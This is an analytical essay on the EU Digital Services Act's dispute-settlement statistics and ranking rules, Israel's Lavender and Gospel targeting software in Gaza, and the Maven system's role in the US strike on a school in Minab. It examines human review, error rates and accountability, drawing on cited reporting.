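According to the Commission, out-of-court dispute settlement bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025 and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. This rate doesn't show how often platforms are wrong overall, because it depends heavily on who appeals. Suppose a platform makes a million decisions and gets 2% of them wrong. If one in 20 wrongly treated users appeals, but only one in 2,000 of the others does, the body receives 1,000 justified appeals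 and 490 unjustified ones. A perfectly accurate body would then overturn 67% of the decisions it reviewed, although the platform was right 98% of the time.

A low rate could mislead in the other direction if the people with the best cases had given up. The rate also depends on how a body counts its decisions. Appeals Centre Europe, in Dublin, can decide for the user by default when a platform doesn't supply the disputed content. Such a decision shows that the platform failed to cooperate and may be no evidence of whether the post broke a rule, so statistics should report these cases separately.

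To estimate the error rate, a body would have to review a random sample of all decisions, including ones nobody contested. The Act doesn't require this, but it does require platforms to report how many of the bodies' decisions they carried out. That number probably matters more to users, because the decisions are non-binding and a user who wins doesn't get the post restored if the platform ignores the decision.

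*Rights without reach* (2025) describes a test by HateAid, a German group that supports victims of online abuse. Between April 2024 and July 2025, the group reported 301 items to five platforms, made 134 internal complaints and took 50 cases to dispute bodies. Lawyers chose only material that was very likely illegal, so the test is better evidence of how the procedures treat strong cases than of how often platforms make mistakes.

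Delay is another problem. The bodies normally have 90 days to decide, or 180 for highly complex disputes. The European Parliament's *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)*, a written question to the Commission, cites a report that cases often remained undecided after these deadlines. A decision that takes three months comes too late for a post about next week's demonstration, even if the user wins.

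The fee rules may also create a bias. Users choose the body, and platforms usually pay for it, so a body that often sides with users could attract more business. The Act bars paying a body's members according to the outcome, but the body still has an interest in being popular. Regulators could check for this by having two bodies decide the same sample of cases without seeing each other's answers.

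### State influence over ranking

Critics of the Act, especially in the United States, argue that it lets governments influence what people read. In a February 2026 report, the Republican-led House Judiciary Committee accused the EU of a long campaign to censor the internet. In legal terms, critics argue that ranking is a form of expression. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about what to include in a feed as protected speech, but it did not decide whether this protection covers feeds that respond only to how users behave.

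The censorship objection has little force against Article 38, which lets people turn off a company's ranking. Users choose whether to see a chronological feed, and the state does not learn which posts it contains.

The objection has more force against Articles 34 and 35. The risks a platform must consider include "negative effects on civic discourse", and people who disagree about politics will disagree about what those are. A company that fears a fine could demote lawful but controversial posts without anyone ordering it to. The Commission, which enforces these articles, is also the EU's executive and has policies of its own to defend. Article 36 goes further by letting the Commission require the largest platforms to take measures for up to three months in a serious crisis, although the platforms choose the measures and the Commission must publish its decision.

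Defenders of the Act can point out that freedom of expression is among the things platforms must protect, and that ranking without state involvement isn't neutral either. Twitter, for example, decided that a reply was worth 27 likes, and European voters had no say in it. That is a good reason for scrutiny, but it doesn't show that a government would choose better weights.

The danger depends on what the regulator asks for. Turning off autoplay or adding a break at midnight affects every viewpoint equally. A limit on videos about sadness requires software to classify videos by mood, and it could hide a support group for people with depression along with the content that makes them worse. A general limit on repetition, with the same cap for football, dieting and politics, would avoid most of that problem. Many football fans would dislike the cap, but they could be allowed to switch it off.

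## Israel's use of Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

In the war that followed the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, Israeli intelligence officers used software to find targets in Gaza much faster than before. Nobody disputes that people approved the strikes, but accounts differ on how much those people checked first. Most of the evidence on this is testimony from anonymous officers and general statements by the Israel Defense Forces (IDF).

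### Gospel and the supply of buildings

Gospel, called Habsora in Hebrew, deals with buildings and other physical objects. In a statement last updated on 19 October 2026, the IDF (2024) describes it as a tool that combines data from many sources and suggests objects for an analyst to investigate. The IDF first used it in operations in 2021. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, later said that an AI-based "machine" had produced 100 new targets a day in the 2021 fighting, whereas the army had at times produced only 50 a year.

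+972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, a November 2023 investigation with the Hebrew news site Local Call, relies on seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence. They said Gospel recommended attacks on the private homes of suspected members of Hamas and of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. According to one former officer, a person looked at each target before an attack but didn't need to spend long on it. Another source said superiors judged the target unit's staff by how many targets they produced. Analysts judged this way have little reason to reject a doubtful building.

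The IDF said it attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war, or about 430 a day. In the 2014 war it attacked 100 to 125 a day, and intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that the air force ran out of militarily valuable targets after three weeks. Generating targets faster removes that limit. But nobody has published how many of the 15,000 targets came from Gospel, and about half of those attacked in the first five days were high-rises and public buildings, which the army could have found without Gospel.

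OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reports that the military credits Gospel with reducing civilian casualties, while critics consider the system unproven. Even if Gospel reduces the number of civilians killed per strike, the total can rise if the air force carries out more strikes. For example, halving the deaths per strike while carrying out four times as many strikes would double the total.

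### How Lavender's ratings become a list

The second system, Lavender, deals with people. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the same two publications, relies on six intelligence officers who served in the war and used AI to find targets. They said that Lavender analysed surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and rated almost everyone from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad.

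The software learns the characteristics of known members and then looks for those traits in everyone else. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, lists examples for a similar machine, such as being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. Many civilians displaced by war also change phones and move often.

A source who had worked with Lavender's data scientists said that the "known members" they used to train it included civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry. A system trained this way is more likely to rate a rescue worker as a militant, because it has learned to associate rescue workers' communication patterns with militants.

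A rating doesn't put anyone on a list until somebody chooses a threshold. These invented numbers show what happens when an officer lowers it:

| Threshold | People marked | Wrongly marked | Error rate on the whole list | Error rate among the people just added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10,000 | 200 | 2% | 2% |
| 80 | 20,000 | 1,000 | 5% | 8% |
| 70 | 37,000 | 3,700 | 10% | 16% |

Lowering the threshold from 80 to 70 adds 17,000 people, of whom 2,700, or almost one in six, are not militants. This higher error rate among the new names cannot be seen from the 10% average. The officer who lowers the threshold chooses to put all these people at risk of attack without looking at any of their files.

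A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said that superiors kept demanding more targets, so on days when too few people had a high enough rating, "we attacked at a lower threshold". At times the lower threshold added police officers and civil defence staff to the targets, though in his view they did not really endanger soldiers. The threshold therefore also affected who counted as a Hamas operative, which is a legal question as much as a statistical one.

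According to B., the list of people the system marked changed constantly in size and reached 37,000 at its peak. This figure does not show how many of them officers approved as targets or how many the air force killed.

### What the officers said about their checks

In earlier wars, the sources said, the army bombed people in their homes only if they were senior commanders, and only after officers had reviewed the evidence on each one. After 7 October, it decided that any member of Hamas's military wing could be bombed at home. That included tens of thousands of people, too many for officers to review individually as they had before.

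About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked. They judged about 90% of the results accurate, and the army then allowed officers to adopt the lists without examining the underlying intelligence or asking why the software had chosen someone.

B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and reviewed dozens a day. He mainly checked that the target was male, which he could tell from a voice. The armed groups' military wings have no women, so if the machine had marked a woman, it had probably made a mistake. B. said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

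This check catches an error only when the person wrongly marked is a woman. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes occurred when a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or some other man, and the check would miss these because the voice is male. If, for example, women made up a fifth of 3,700 people wrongly marked, the check would remove 740 of them and leave 2,960.

Other software then tracked the people on the list. One program, "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a marked person entered the family home. A source told Abraham that he had once added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had dropped. Looking back, he considered it a serious decision, and he said such decisions were not made at high levels.

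The sources also described preset allowances for civilian deaths. One source said officers could accept up to 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, and another said up to 15. B. said the number started at 15, fell to five after the first week and later rose again. For a few senior commanders, the army reportedly accepted more than 100.

Some officers defended these methods. One argued that nobody has time in a war to investigate every junior militant, so an army has to accept the machine's errors. B. trusted statistics more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. He has a point about grieving soldiers, but the software didn't remove human anger from the process, because people still chose the threshold and the number of civilians they were willing to kill.

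### The military's reply

The IDF rejected this account in a reply to the Guardian, which had received the material from +972. It said it does not use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives whom the military may attack.

According to the IDF's longer statement, an analyst independently examines the evidence and identifies the target, an authorised intelligence officer approves it, and a commander decides whether to strike. The IDF says that appearing in Lavender can't be the only reason to target someone, and that every strike needs its own assessment of the expected civilian harm. By this account, a general allowance of 15 or 20 civilian deaths would break the rules.

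UPI (2024) questioned the IDF's distinction between a database and a target list. UPI reasoned that because Israel claims the right to attack any Hamas target, a database of alleged Hamas members is effectively a list of potential targets. But such a list is dangerous mainly if nobody checks it properly, so the IDF's distinction depends on how well analysts check it.

Two earlier remarks are hard to reconcile with the IDF's current position. In November 2023 its spokesperson said that Gospel allowed the use of automatic tools "to produce targets at a fast pace", but the IDF now says that such tools cannot generate targets on their own. The spokesperson may have meant candidates for an analyst to examine. +972 also obtained footage of a private lecture in 2023 in which the head of Unit 8200's AI centre described a machine that found "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants.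 He said that his staff ranked the results and set a threshold. He didn't name Lavender, and he stressed that people made the final decisions, but the system he described does predict who is a militant.

The officers and the IDF could both be telling the truth, since the IDF describes its rules and the officers describe what they did. An army's rules can require an independent examination even if, under pressure, the army accepts one that takes 20 seconds. However, the accounts of six officers can't show how every unit worked.

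The IDF has not published Lavender's error rates or thresholds, how long analysts spend on each person, or how often they reject a suggestion. +972 has not published the sample check or any target files, and it withholds its sources' names to protect them. Neither has shown how many of the 37,000 people the IDF approved for attack, how many it struck, or how many of those struck were civilians. The most useful record would be a log of rejected suggestions with reasons. If analysts almost never rejected a name, that would strongly support the account officers gave +972.

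### The numbers

If officers had approved all 37,000 people at 20 seconds each, the work would have taken

37,000 × 20 seconds = 740,000 seconds ≈ 206 hours

At 20 seconds per person, ten officers working ten hours a day would have finished checking the list of 37,000 people in just over two days. At an hour per person, 200 analysts working the same hours would have needed 18 or 19 days. Kochavi said that the army's target division had hundreds of officers and soldiers. They had other work, and not all of them were analysts, but an hour per person might still have been possible in a war that lasted far longer than three weeks. B.'s workload also suggests there was time for longer checks, because 60 checks of 20 seconds take only 20 minutes a day. The army seems to have kept the checks short as much because of its priorities as because of physical limits.

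An error rate of 10% would mean 3,700 people wrongly marked. If the sample contained 300 people, sampling error alone means the true figure could be anywhere from about 2,400 to 5,000. More seriously, Abraham reports that the staff checked for "affiliation with Hamas", but Hamas also ran Gaza's government, and a clerk or police officer can be affiliated with it without being a fighter. The share of people whom the army could not lawfully attack may therefore have been higher than 10%. The result also applied only to the threshold in use during the check, and officers later changed that threshold. A bank that changed the cut-off on its credit model would have to test the model again.

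A system with a 10% error rate can also seem extremely accurate. If 3,700 of the people marked were not militants, Lavender would still have correctly left out 99.8% of Gaza's non-militants. When software screens a large population for a small group, even a tiny rate of false alarms can produce thousands of errors.

### What the law of armed conflict requires a reviewer to know

The principles of distinction, proportionality and precautions govern such attacks. Their best-known written form is the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Israel hasn't joined that treaty, but the basic rules also bind states as customary law, and the IDF says it follows them.

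The principle of distinction allows attacks only on fighters and military objectives, not on civilians. Under the IDF's directives, a person is a lawful target if they belong to an organised armed group or directly take part in hostilities. Under the Protocol, anyone whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. A reviewer would need to know whether the phone still belongs to the suspect and whether the suspect is in the military wing rather than the police, and hearing a male voice does not establish either.

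The law sets no percentage for how certain an attacker must be, so a list that is 90% accurate isn't automatically unlawful. But the list's average accuracy is a poor substitute for evidence about a particular person. If the file shows that a phone passed to a new user last month, the reviewer has a specific reason to doubt the identification, however accurate the system is overall.

Proportionality prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The reviewer has to know who is in the building, what the bomb will do to it and neighbouring buildings, and what killing the target would achieve. A preset allowance covers only the number of deaths, not the advantage. It could be lawful as a threshold above which a more senior officer must approve the strike, if someone still assesses every strike below it. The sources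 said that it worked as permission instead. Killing a man whom Lavender wrongly marked brings no military advantage, so no number of civilian deaths could be proportionate.

Attackers must also take feasible precautions. They have to verify the target, choose weapons and timing that reduce harm to civilians, and cancel an attack if it becomes clear that the target is a civilian. The sources said the air force used only unguided bombs against junior militants, to save expensive guided ones, and usually attacked at night when families were at home. On several occasions the intended target wasn't there. The IDF replied that it chooses munitions with civilians in mind, that a clear majority are guided, and that aircraft calculate a precise release point for the rest.

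What is feasible depends on the situation. A commander may have only seconds to respond to a crew about to launch a rocket, but usually has time to check whether a junior militant asleep at home is the right man and whether soldiers could attack him somewhere else. Seconds can also be enough for a final confirmation if an analyst has already examined the evidence and someone else has assessed the harm to civilians. B. said that his approval was subject to a separate check of collateral damage. But 20 seconds is too short if it is the only examination of whether a person is a fighter. The cadets in the aircraft experiments had only seven or ten seconds, but they could compare the machine's advice with a picture.

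### Testimony and legal analysis from 2026

In September 2026, Abraham and his co-director Rachel Szor premiered a documentary based on interviews with 24 Israeli soldiers, most of them intelligence officers. Its title is a Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. The directors write in +972 Magazine's *‘NAZA’* (2026) that they had already published some of the testimony in earlier investigations, so the film is only partly new confirmation.

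The film also suggests that some civilian deaths resulted from policy rather than mistakes. One officer described clearing bombings in hundreds of cases despite knowing that a family was at home, from the sound of a television or a crying baby. The directors conclude that the killing of civilians was intentional and not a by-product of the war. More time and better information could have helped the men who were wrongly marked because of a phone, but an officer who knows a family is home and follows a policy of accepting their deaths would approve the same strike even after an hour's study.

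Israel condemned the film before almost anyone had seen it, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Almost no one has seen NAZA*. Zlochin (2026), in *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel*, objects that the film presents a system for minimising casualties as deliberate mass killing, and doubts that its witnesses had first-hand knowledge of the decisions. His first objection is partly right. Proportionality requires estimating civilian deaths before a strike, so an estimate alone proves nothing about intent. How high the limit on expected civilian deaths was, and whether officers cancelled strikes that exceeded it, matter much more. His second objection applies to some testimony, since an intelligence officer may not see a commander's legal advice, but not to B.'s description of his own 20-second checks.

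In a netzpolitik.org interview, *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak discuss a legal analysis that found that Lavender violates international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict). That conclusion is persuasive for the army's use of Lavender in the first weeks if the officers' account is accurate, but outside lawyers depend heavily on that same account for their facts. If analysts in fact used the database only as a starting point, its use would be much easier to defend.

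Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argues that the law examines attacks one at a time, which reveals little about their combined result when an army produces targets by the thousand. For example, with a limit of 15 civilians per strike, 1,000 strikes could kill as many as 15,000 civilians without any officer exceeding the limit. By February 2026, Gaza's Health Ministry had recorded more than 72,000 deaths. That total includes fighters, and nobody has determined how many of the deaths came from strikes that began with a software suggestion.

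Ben Daniel also claims that Israel could not have killed on this scale without AI, which is harder to establish. He cites a newspaper account in which Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu learned, two days into the war, that the army had too few approved targets. Netanyahu reportedly replied that he didn't care about targets and told the army to bring down buildings. A government with that attitude might have ordered heavy bombing whatever software it had. Lavender and Gospel may have mattered more because they gave officers a file and a stated reason for each strike, which made strikes easier to approve.

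An army can check its predictions of civilian deaths across many strikes, as well as reviewing individual target files. According to +972 Magazine's sources, Israeli target files record how many civilians an attack is likely to kill. Investigators could compare those predictions with the number who died, as banks compare predicted defaults with real ones. If strikes predicted to kill five civilians regularly killed ten, commanders would have to correct the estimates before approving more. Counting bodies under rubble is slow and incomplete, but even a few hundred well-documented strikes could reveal a large and consistent error.

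## The Maven targeting system and the strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, US missiles hit a girls' primary school in the southern town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The US military was using the Maven Smart System, an AI-enabled platform, to plan its strikes, so many people suspected that AI had picked the school. Later reporting points mainly to a database entry that was years out of date and that several people could have corrected. Investigators have reportedly also criticised staff for relying too much on Maven. The Pentagon has not published its findings, and most of the evidence comes from anonymous officials who spoke to journalists.

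### What Maven does

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 with Google as an early partner. According to Democracy Now!, Google pulled out after more than 3,000 of its workers signed a letter against the project, and the data company Palantir took over.

Palantir's Maven Smart System combines satellite images, radar, intelligence reports and other data in one program. It can suggest targets, help staff rank them and help work out how to hit each one, including the fuel and munitions required. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that staff plan a strike by clicking and dragging items on a screen, which reduces hours or days of work to minutes. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that senior US officials confirmed the Pentagon used Maven in Iran to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons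 for them.

None of these functions necessarily checks whether a building is still used for the purpose listed in the database. Maven could give a building the right priority for a naval headquarters and recommend a suitable missile years after the navy had moved out.

Maven also uses Claude, a language model from Anthropic, which was then in a public dispute with the Pentagon. Accounts of Claude's role differ. Albergotti describes it as quickly scanning and summarising documents. The New York Times (2026) reports that Claude works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers but does not directly create targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

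That number is suspiciously close to the total for all the strikes that day. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 targets were attacked with Maven's help in the first 24 hours, so The Decoder may have attributed the whole system's output to Claude. But there may be little practical difference between a point of interest and a suggested target if a busy officer accepts most of what the software highlights.

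A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to review the intelligence. That is a serious concern for targets that software finds during the fighting, but less so for a fixed building like the one in Minab, which planners could have checked at any time in the weeks or years before the war.

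The accuracy figures that critics cite are old. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Palantir has probably improved the software since then. The figures also have little to do with Minab, where the military knew where the building was but was wrong about who used it.

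Three weeks after the strike, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg wrote in a memo that Maven would become a "program of record", which gives it stable long-term funding. The investigation was still under way, and the Pentagon did not yet know whether Maven had contributed to the mistake. According to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026), every US combatant command already used the system.

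### A school on an old naval base

The school building was once part of a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Satellite images reviewed by The New York Times show that it was fenced off from the base at some point between 2013 and 2016. Workers removed the watchtowers, opened three public entrances, painted a sports field on the asphalt and coloured the walls blue and pink. The school had been online for years, and Reuters found it in Iranian business listings.

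The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which helps the US military develop targets, still had the building coded as a military target. Its main target database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual data entry. The Decoder, summarising a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that its replacement is years behind schedule and that government auditors had pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020.

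DIA analysts had the first chance to prevent the strike, by updating the entry. They gave Iran's navy a lower priority than subjects such as Iran's missiles, China and North Korea. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had become a "moribund" career field during two decades of counterterrorism. He could barely find people for such jobs in 2017.

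In 2019, one analyst recorded signs that a school had replaced the naval facility, but typed the note into a digital tool with no link to the target database. Other people reviewed the site several times in later years, and still nobody updated the database, according to press reports cited in a letter from 25 senators published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026).

Writing a note in an official tool is a reasonable way to report a change, so it would be unfair to blame the analyst alone. The managers responsible for the two systems could have connected them, or at least required someone to copy important notes across. The Decoder reports that at least two intelligence databases have never been linked to the target database, so other warnings may have been lost in the same way.

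### The last checks before the strike

When DIA data is old, intelligence officers are supposed to update it with recent imagery from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. Officers at US Central Command (CENTCOM), the headquarters running the war, are also responsible for checking the data they receive. Instead, they created the coordinates from the outdated DIA data. The New York Times notes that information sometimes goes unverified in the opening days of a war.

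Former military officials told Albergotti that human reviewers would also have looked at the target 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If they noticed an anomaly, they could request a closer review by software that compares satellite images pixel by pixel. But a reviewer who sees only outdated information has little reason to request this comparison, even though the software is the tool best suited to detecting a change. The military could avoid this by running the comparison automatically for every fixed target with an old entry.

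US procedure also includes target vetting, an optional step that checks the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting for the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable. CENTCOM reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether anyone requested vetting.

The most damaging reports came in July. Cohen writes in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that senior commanders bypassed warnings in critical databases that the intelligence on possible Iranian targets was severely out of date. Two sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), the alerts were built into the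 Pentagon's target-development platform and repeatedly flagged the intelligence for re-verification.

If this is accurate, the commanders had the clearest opportunity to prevent the strike. To stop it, they needed to know only that nobody had recently confirmed that the building wasn't a school. The wish for speed is also a weak excuse when the target can't move. It makes sense to hit ships and missile launchers early because they can disperse once a war begins, but an office on a naval base will still be there the next day. By July, the head of CENTCOM, Admiral Brad Cooper, was reportedly telling Washington that the list of targets was mostly exhausted.

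Lawyers also had a chance to object before final approval. Under US doctrine, military lawyers take part in targeting at every level of command and confirm that proposed targets are lawful. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the strike, points out that a lawyer who relied on the DIA's classification would not have found the mistake. A lawyer could have asked how old the classification was, and a standard form showing the date of the last verification would have made that question hard to forget.

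Congress had created a Pentagon office to prevent the accidental targeting of civilians, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth "dramatically scaled back" the office before the war, according to Michigan Public (2026). A full-sized office might have looked for schools near the targets on the list, and the Minab school was visible in commercial satellite images. However, nobody has shown that such an office would have saved the school.

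People may have had one more chance to intervene on the day of the strike. According to Just Security, three missiles struck the compound in rapid succession. After the first, the principal reportedly moved pupils to a prayer room and called parents to collect them, and the second hit that room. Investigators would need to establish whether anyone at CENTCOM could have seen the result of the first strike in time to stop the others. If the later missiles were already in the air, there was probably no real opportunity to intervene.

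### Several checks of the same entry

An invented calculation shows why old target lists are dangerous in a large campaign. If a share *r* of military sites changes use each year, then after *t* years

share changed = 1 − (1 − r)^t

If 1% of sites change each year, about 6.8% will have changed after seven years, the reported age of the imagery used for Minab. On a list of 1,000 targets, that is about 68 sites. Most might be empty or serve another military purpose, but a few could be full of civilians.

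Four checks give much more protection if they are independent. If each misses 10% of outdated entries, all four will miss the same entry only once in 10,000 times (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1), and the military would almost certainly catch all 68. But if the three later reviewers simply read what the first one approved, they will miss every entry the first one missed. About seven of the 68 outdated sites would then remain on the list, each with four signatures.

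The second case seems closer to what happened at Minab. CENTCOM's officers, the reviewers and the lawyers could all have worked conscientiously with the information they had and still approved the school as a target. One more check against a different source, such as a recent photograph or an ordinary online map, would probably have helped more than several more approvals based on the DIA's entry.

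Checking the targets against new images would have been feasible. At an hour per target, 25 analysts could check 1,000 sites in a 40-hour week. The DIA and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency have dozens or even hundreds of analysts at the combatant commands, and the senators wrote that the administration had spent weeks planning the war. The analysts had other work, and the full list was longer than the first day's targets, but the military could have started with the oldest entries and with buildings in towns.

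### Human error or over-reliance on Maven

Officials conducting the preliminary inquiry considered whether AI models or other software were at fault, but in March they thought the strike more likely reflected a common kind of human error, The New York Times reported. Albergotti's sources agreed, saying that the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets, while the Minab base would have been on a list that people had compiled over decades.

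Similar targeting mistakes have happened many times without modern AI. In 1999, US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because the CIA had supplied the wrong location, based partly on old maps. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) cites two later US strikes in Afghanistan, one that killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in 2015 and another that killed ten civilians in 2021.

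Albergotti goes further and argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since a closer look at satellite images or a simple internet search could have revealed the school. That may be true of a system told to search for schools, but the software CENTCOM was using would not necessarily have looked for them, and it evidently did not prevent the strike.

Bloomberg's investigation, published on 18 September, complicated the account of simple human error. According to Torpey (2026), in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*, Bloomberg cited officials involved in the unreleased Pentagon review, who described a series of preventable failures, including over-reliance on Palantir's technology. A Chinese state television summary, 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), reports more specifically that some CENTCOM staff had expected Maven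 to flag outdated information or inconsistencies in the basic intelligence on potential targets.

A Palantir spokesperson replied that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence. This may accurately describe Palantir's contract, but it doesn't answer the criticism of the staff. It suggests that CENTCOM's officers were relying on a check that Palantir had never agreed to provide.

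The March and September accounts therefore conflict less than they appear to in the headlines. People created the false entry and failed to correct it, but Maven could still have contributed to the strike if officers took the absence of an alert as evidence that the information was sound. Treating a missing alert this way is a form of automation bias. Some military planners in 2026 apparently assumed that software had verified the information, much as their predecessors in 1999 had assumed that the CIA had verified the site in Belgrade.

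It also closely resembles the responsibility gap that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe, because officers seem to have overestimated what the software would do. As part of the remedy, the Pentagon has to decide who checks the age of each entry, write that duty into the contract or an officer's job description, and tell everyone else who has it.

The July reports are harder to reconcile with the September ones. If the target-development platform displayed repeated warnings about old data, it is odd that staff were relying on Maven for them. Perhaps senior commanders dismissed the warnings in one system, and officers who later worked in Maven never saw them. In that case Maven would have made an uncertain target look settled. Just Security raised a similar concern when it wrote that such software could give an old classification a "false aura of analytical confidence". Maven's logs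 and screen recordings, if the military kept any, could show what each officer saw.

Some targeting experts want more automation. Software could compare the target list with services such as Google Maps and send any conflict to a person for review. This seems a good idea because it adds an independent source and asks people to examine only the doubtful cases. But the software should not remove targets by itself, since an enemy could label a barracks as a school online. It would also achieve little if commanders could dismiss its alerts as easily as they reportedly dismissed the earlier ones. A stronger design would keep an outdated target off the strike list until a named officer had verified it or recorded a reason for going ahead.

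### The intelligence review that nobody ordered

After a strike, the US military carries out a "battle damage assessment" in up to three stages. The first two establish basic facts, such as whether the weapon hit and damaged its intended target. CENTCOM had these results within a week of the Minab strike, and they indicated that the United States was responsible. In the third stage, analysts, usually from the DIA, examine all the relevant images and intelligence to work out more fully what happened.

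Cohen's sources said that nobody had ordered the third stage by early July, which they called unprecedented for such a notable strike. A US official replied that a separate investigation, led by a general from outside CENTCOM, was meant to replace it, and that the two could not take place at once. But one of the sources said both could have gone ahead if leaders had wanted them to.

The official's reply is partly persuasive, because the DIA had supplied the faulty data and would have been reviewing its own mistake. But an investigation into fault takes months, and commanders needed to know within days whether other targets had the same defect. CENTCOM also restricted the investigation's interviews to a handful of officers, so people planning new strikes could not learn from them. The number of targets hit passed 13,000 in the first month.

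A less flattering explanation, according to one source, is that Pentagon and CENTCOM leaders did not want another embarrassing assessment from the DIA. In 2025 the agency had contradicted President Trump's claim that US strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities. The White House was angry, and the agency's director was later fired. Outsiders can't verify the leaders' motive, but the firing gave the agency good reason not to volunteer another unwelcome finding.

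Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on preventing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", not whether a human or a machine decides. Without such checks, an army can't tell whether its tools make mistakes more or less common.

### A finished report that stayed secret

The outside general submitted the investigation's findings to CENTCOM in April, and CENTCOM kept them. Using an outside general gave the inquiry some independence, but CENTCOM, whose own conduct was under investigation, still controlled what happened to the findings. An official told Cohen that the delay was due to failures that went back years and needed further examination. That could explain some delay in finishing the report, but it hardly explains withholding all of it from Congress.

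An Associated Press reconstruction in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) cites a US official who said the military had evidence almost immediately that the school's site had been hit. Trump nevertheless blamed Iran at first, although the attack used Tomahawk missiles, which Iran does not have. In July he told Fox News that he didn't think there could be "a conclusive report".

On 13 July the 25 senators asked Hegseth and Cooper to provide the complete investigation, an unclassified version for the public, a plan to prevent similar mistakes and a briefing by 20 July. The request was not binding, and the deadline passed without publication. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report from October, states that Hegseth's advisers had told staff not to release the report until after the elections of 3 November at the earliest.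 O'Connor reported on 26 November that the Pentagon had still not released the findings.

A congressional majority can issue subpoenas, and the Republicans' defeats in November make Congress more likely to do so. Until then, the public depends on leaks. These have been unusually detailed, but each source chooses what to disclose and may want to protect a particular agency. CENTCOM officials have an interest in blaming the DIA's data or Palantir's software, while the DIA and Palantir would rather shift attention to the commanders who used them.

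The UN High Commissioner for Human Rights and several UN special rapporteurs called for an independent investigation. Outside investigators can interview families, examine missile fragments and compare satellite images, but they would need access to US systems to find out which warnings a commander dismissed, and the US government is unlikely to grant it.

The report's contents could also affect whether anyone is punished. Just Security considers a war-crimes conviction unlikely, because international criminal law generally requires intent and nobody appears to have known that the building was a school. It considers a case under US military law more realistic, because that law punishes dereliction of duty even when it results from negligence. Its analysis predates the reports of bypassed warnings. If true, those reports would considerably strengthen a dereliction case without proving that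 any commander intended to hit a school. A commander who overrides an alert about old data can't easily claim to have been unaware of the problem.

### How many people died

Sources disagree about the number of dead, and especially about how many were children:

| Source | Total killed | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan Public, March | At least 165 | "Many" |
| Iranian officials, cited by The New York Times in March | At least 175 | Most |
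| The senators' letter, July | At least 175 | About 120 |
| Iranian state media, cited by Cohen | 182 | 168 |
| Torpey, September | More than 150 | At least 123 |
| O'Connor, November | 156 | 120 |

The Iranian state media figure includes 14 adults, while O'Connor's implies 36. The New Arab describes the 14 as teachers, so that count may omit parents who had come to collect their children. It may instead classify some older victims differently, and the totals alone can't show which explanation is correct.

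Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* describes how the group, which researches civilian harm in conflicts, spent months going through public information and recorded the names and ages of the dead. This method is better because anyone can check a list of names for duplicates and omissions, and relatives can correct it. The Pentagon could publish its own list.

### Whether to pause after a serious mistake

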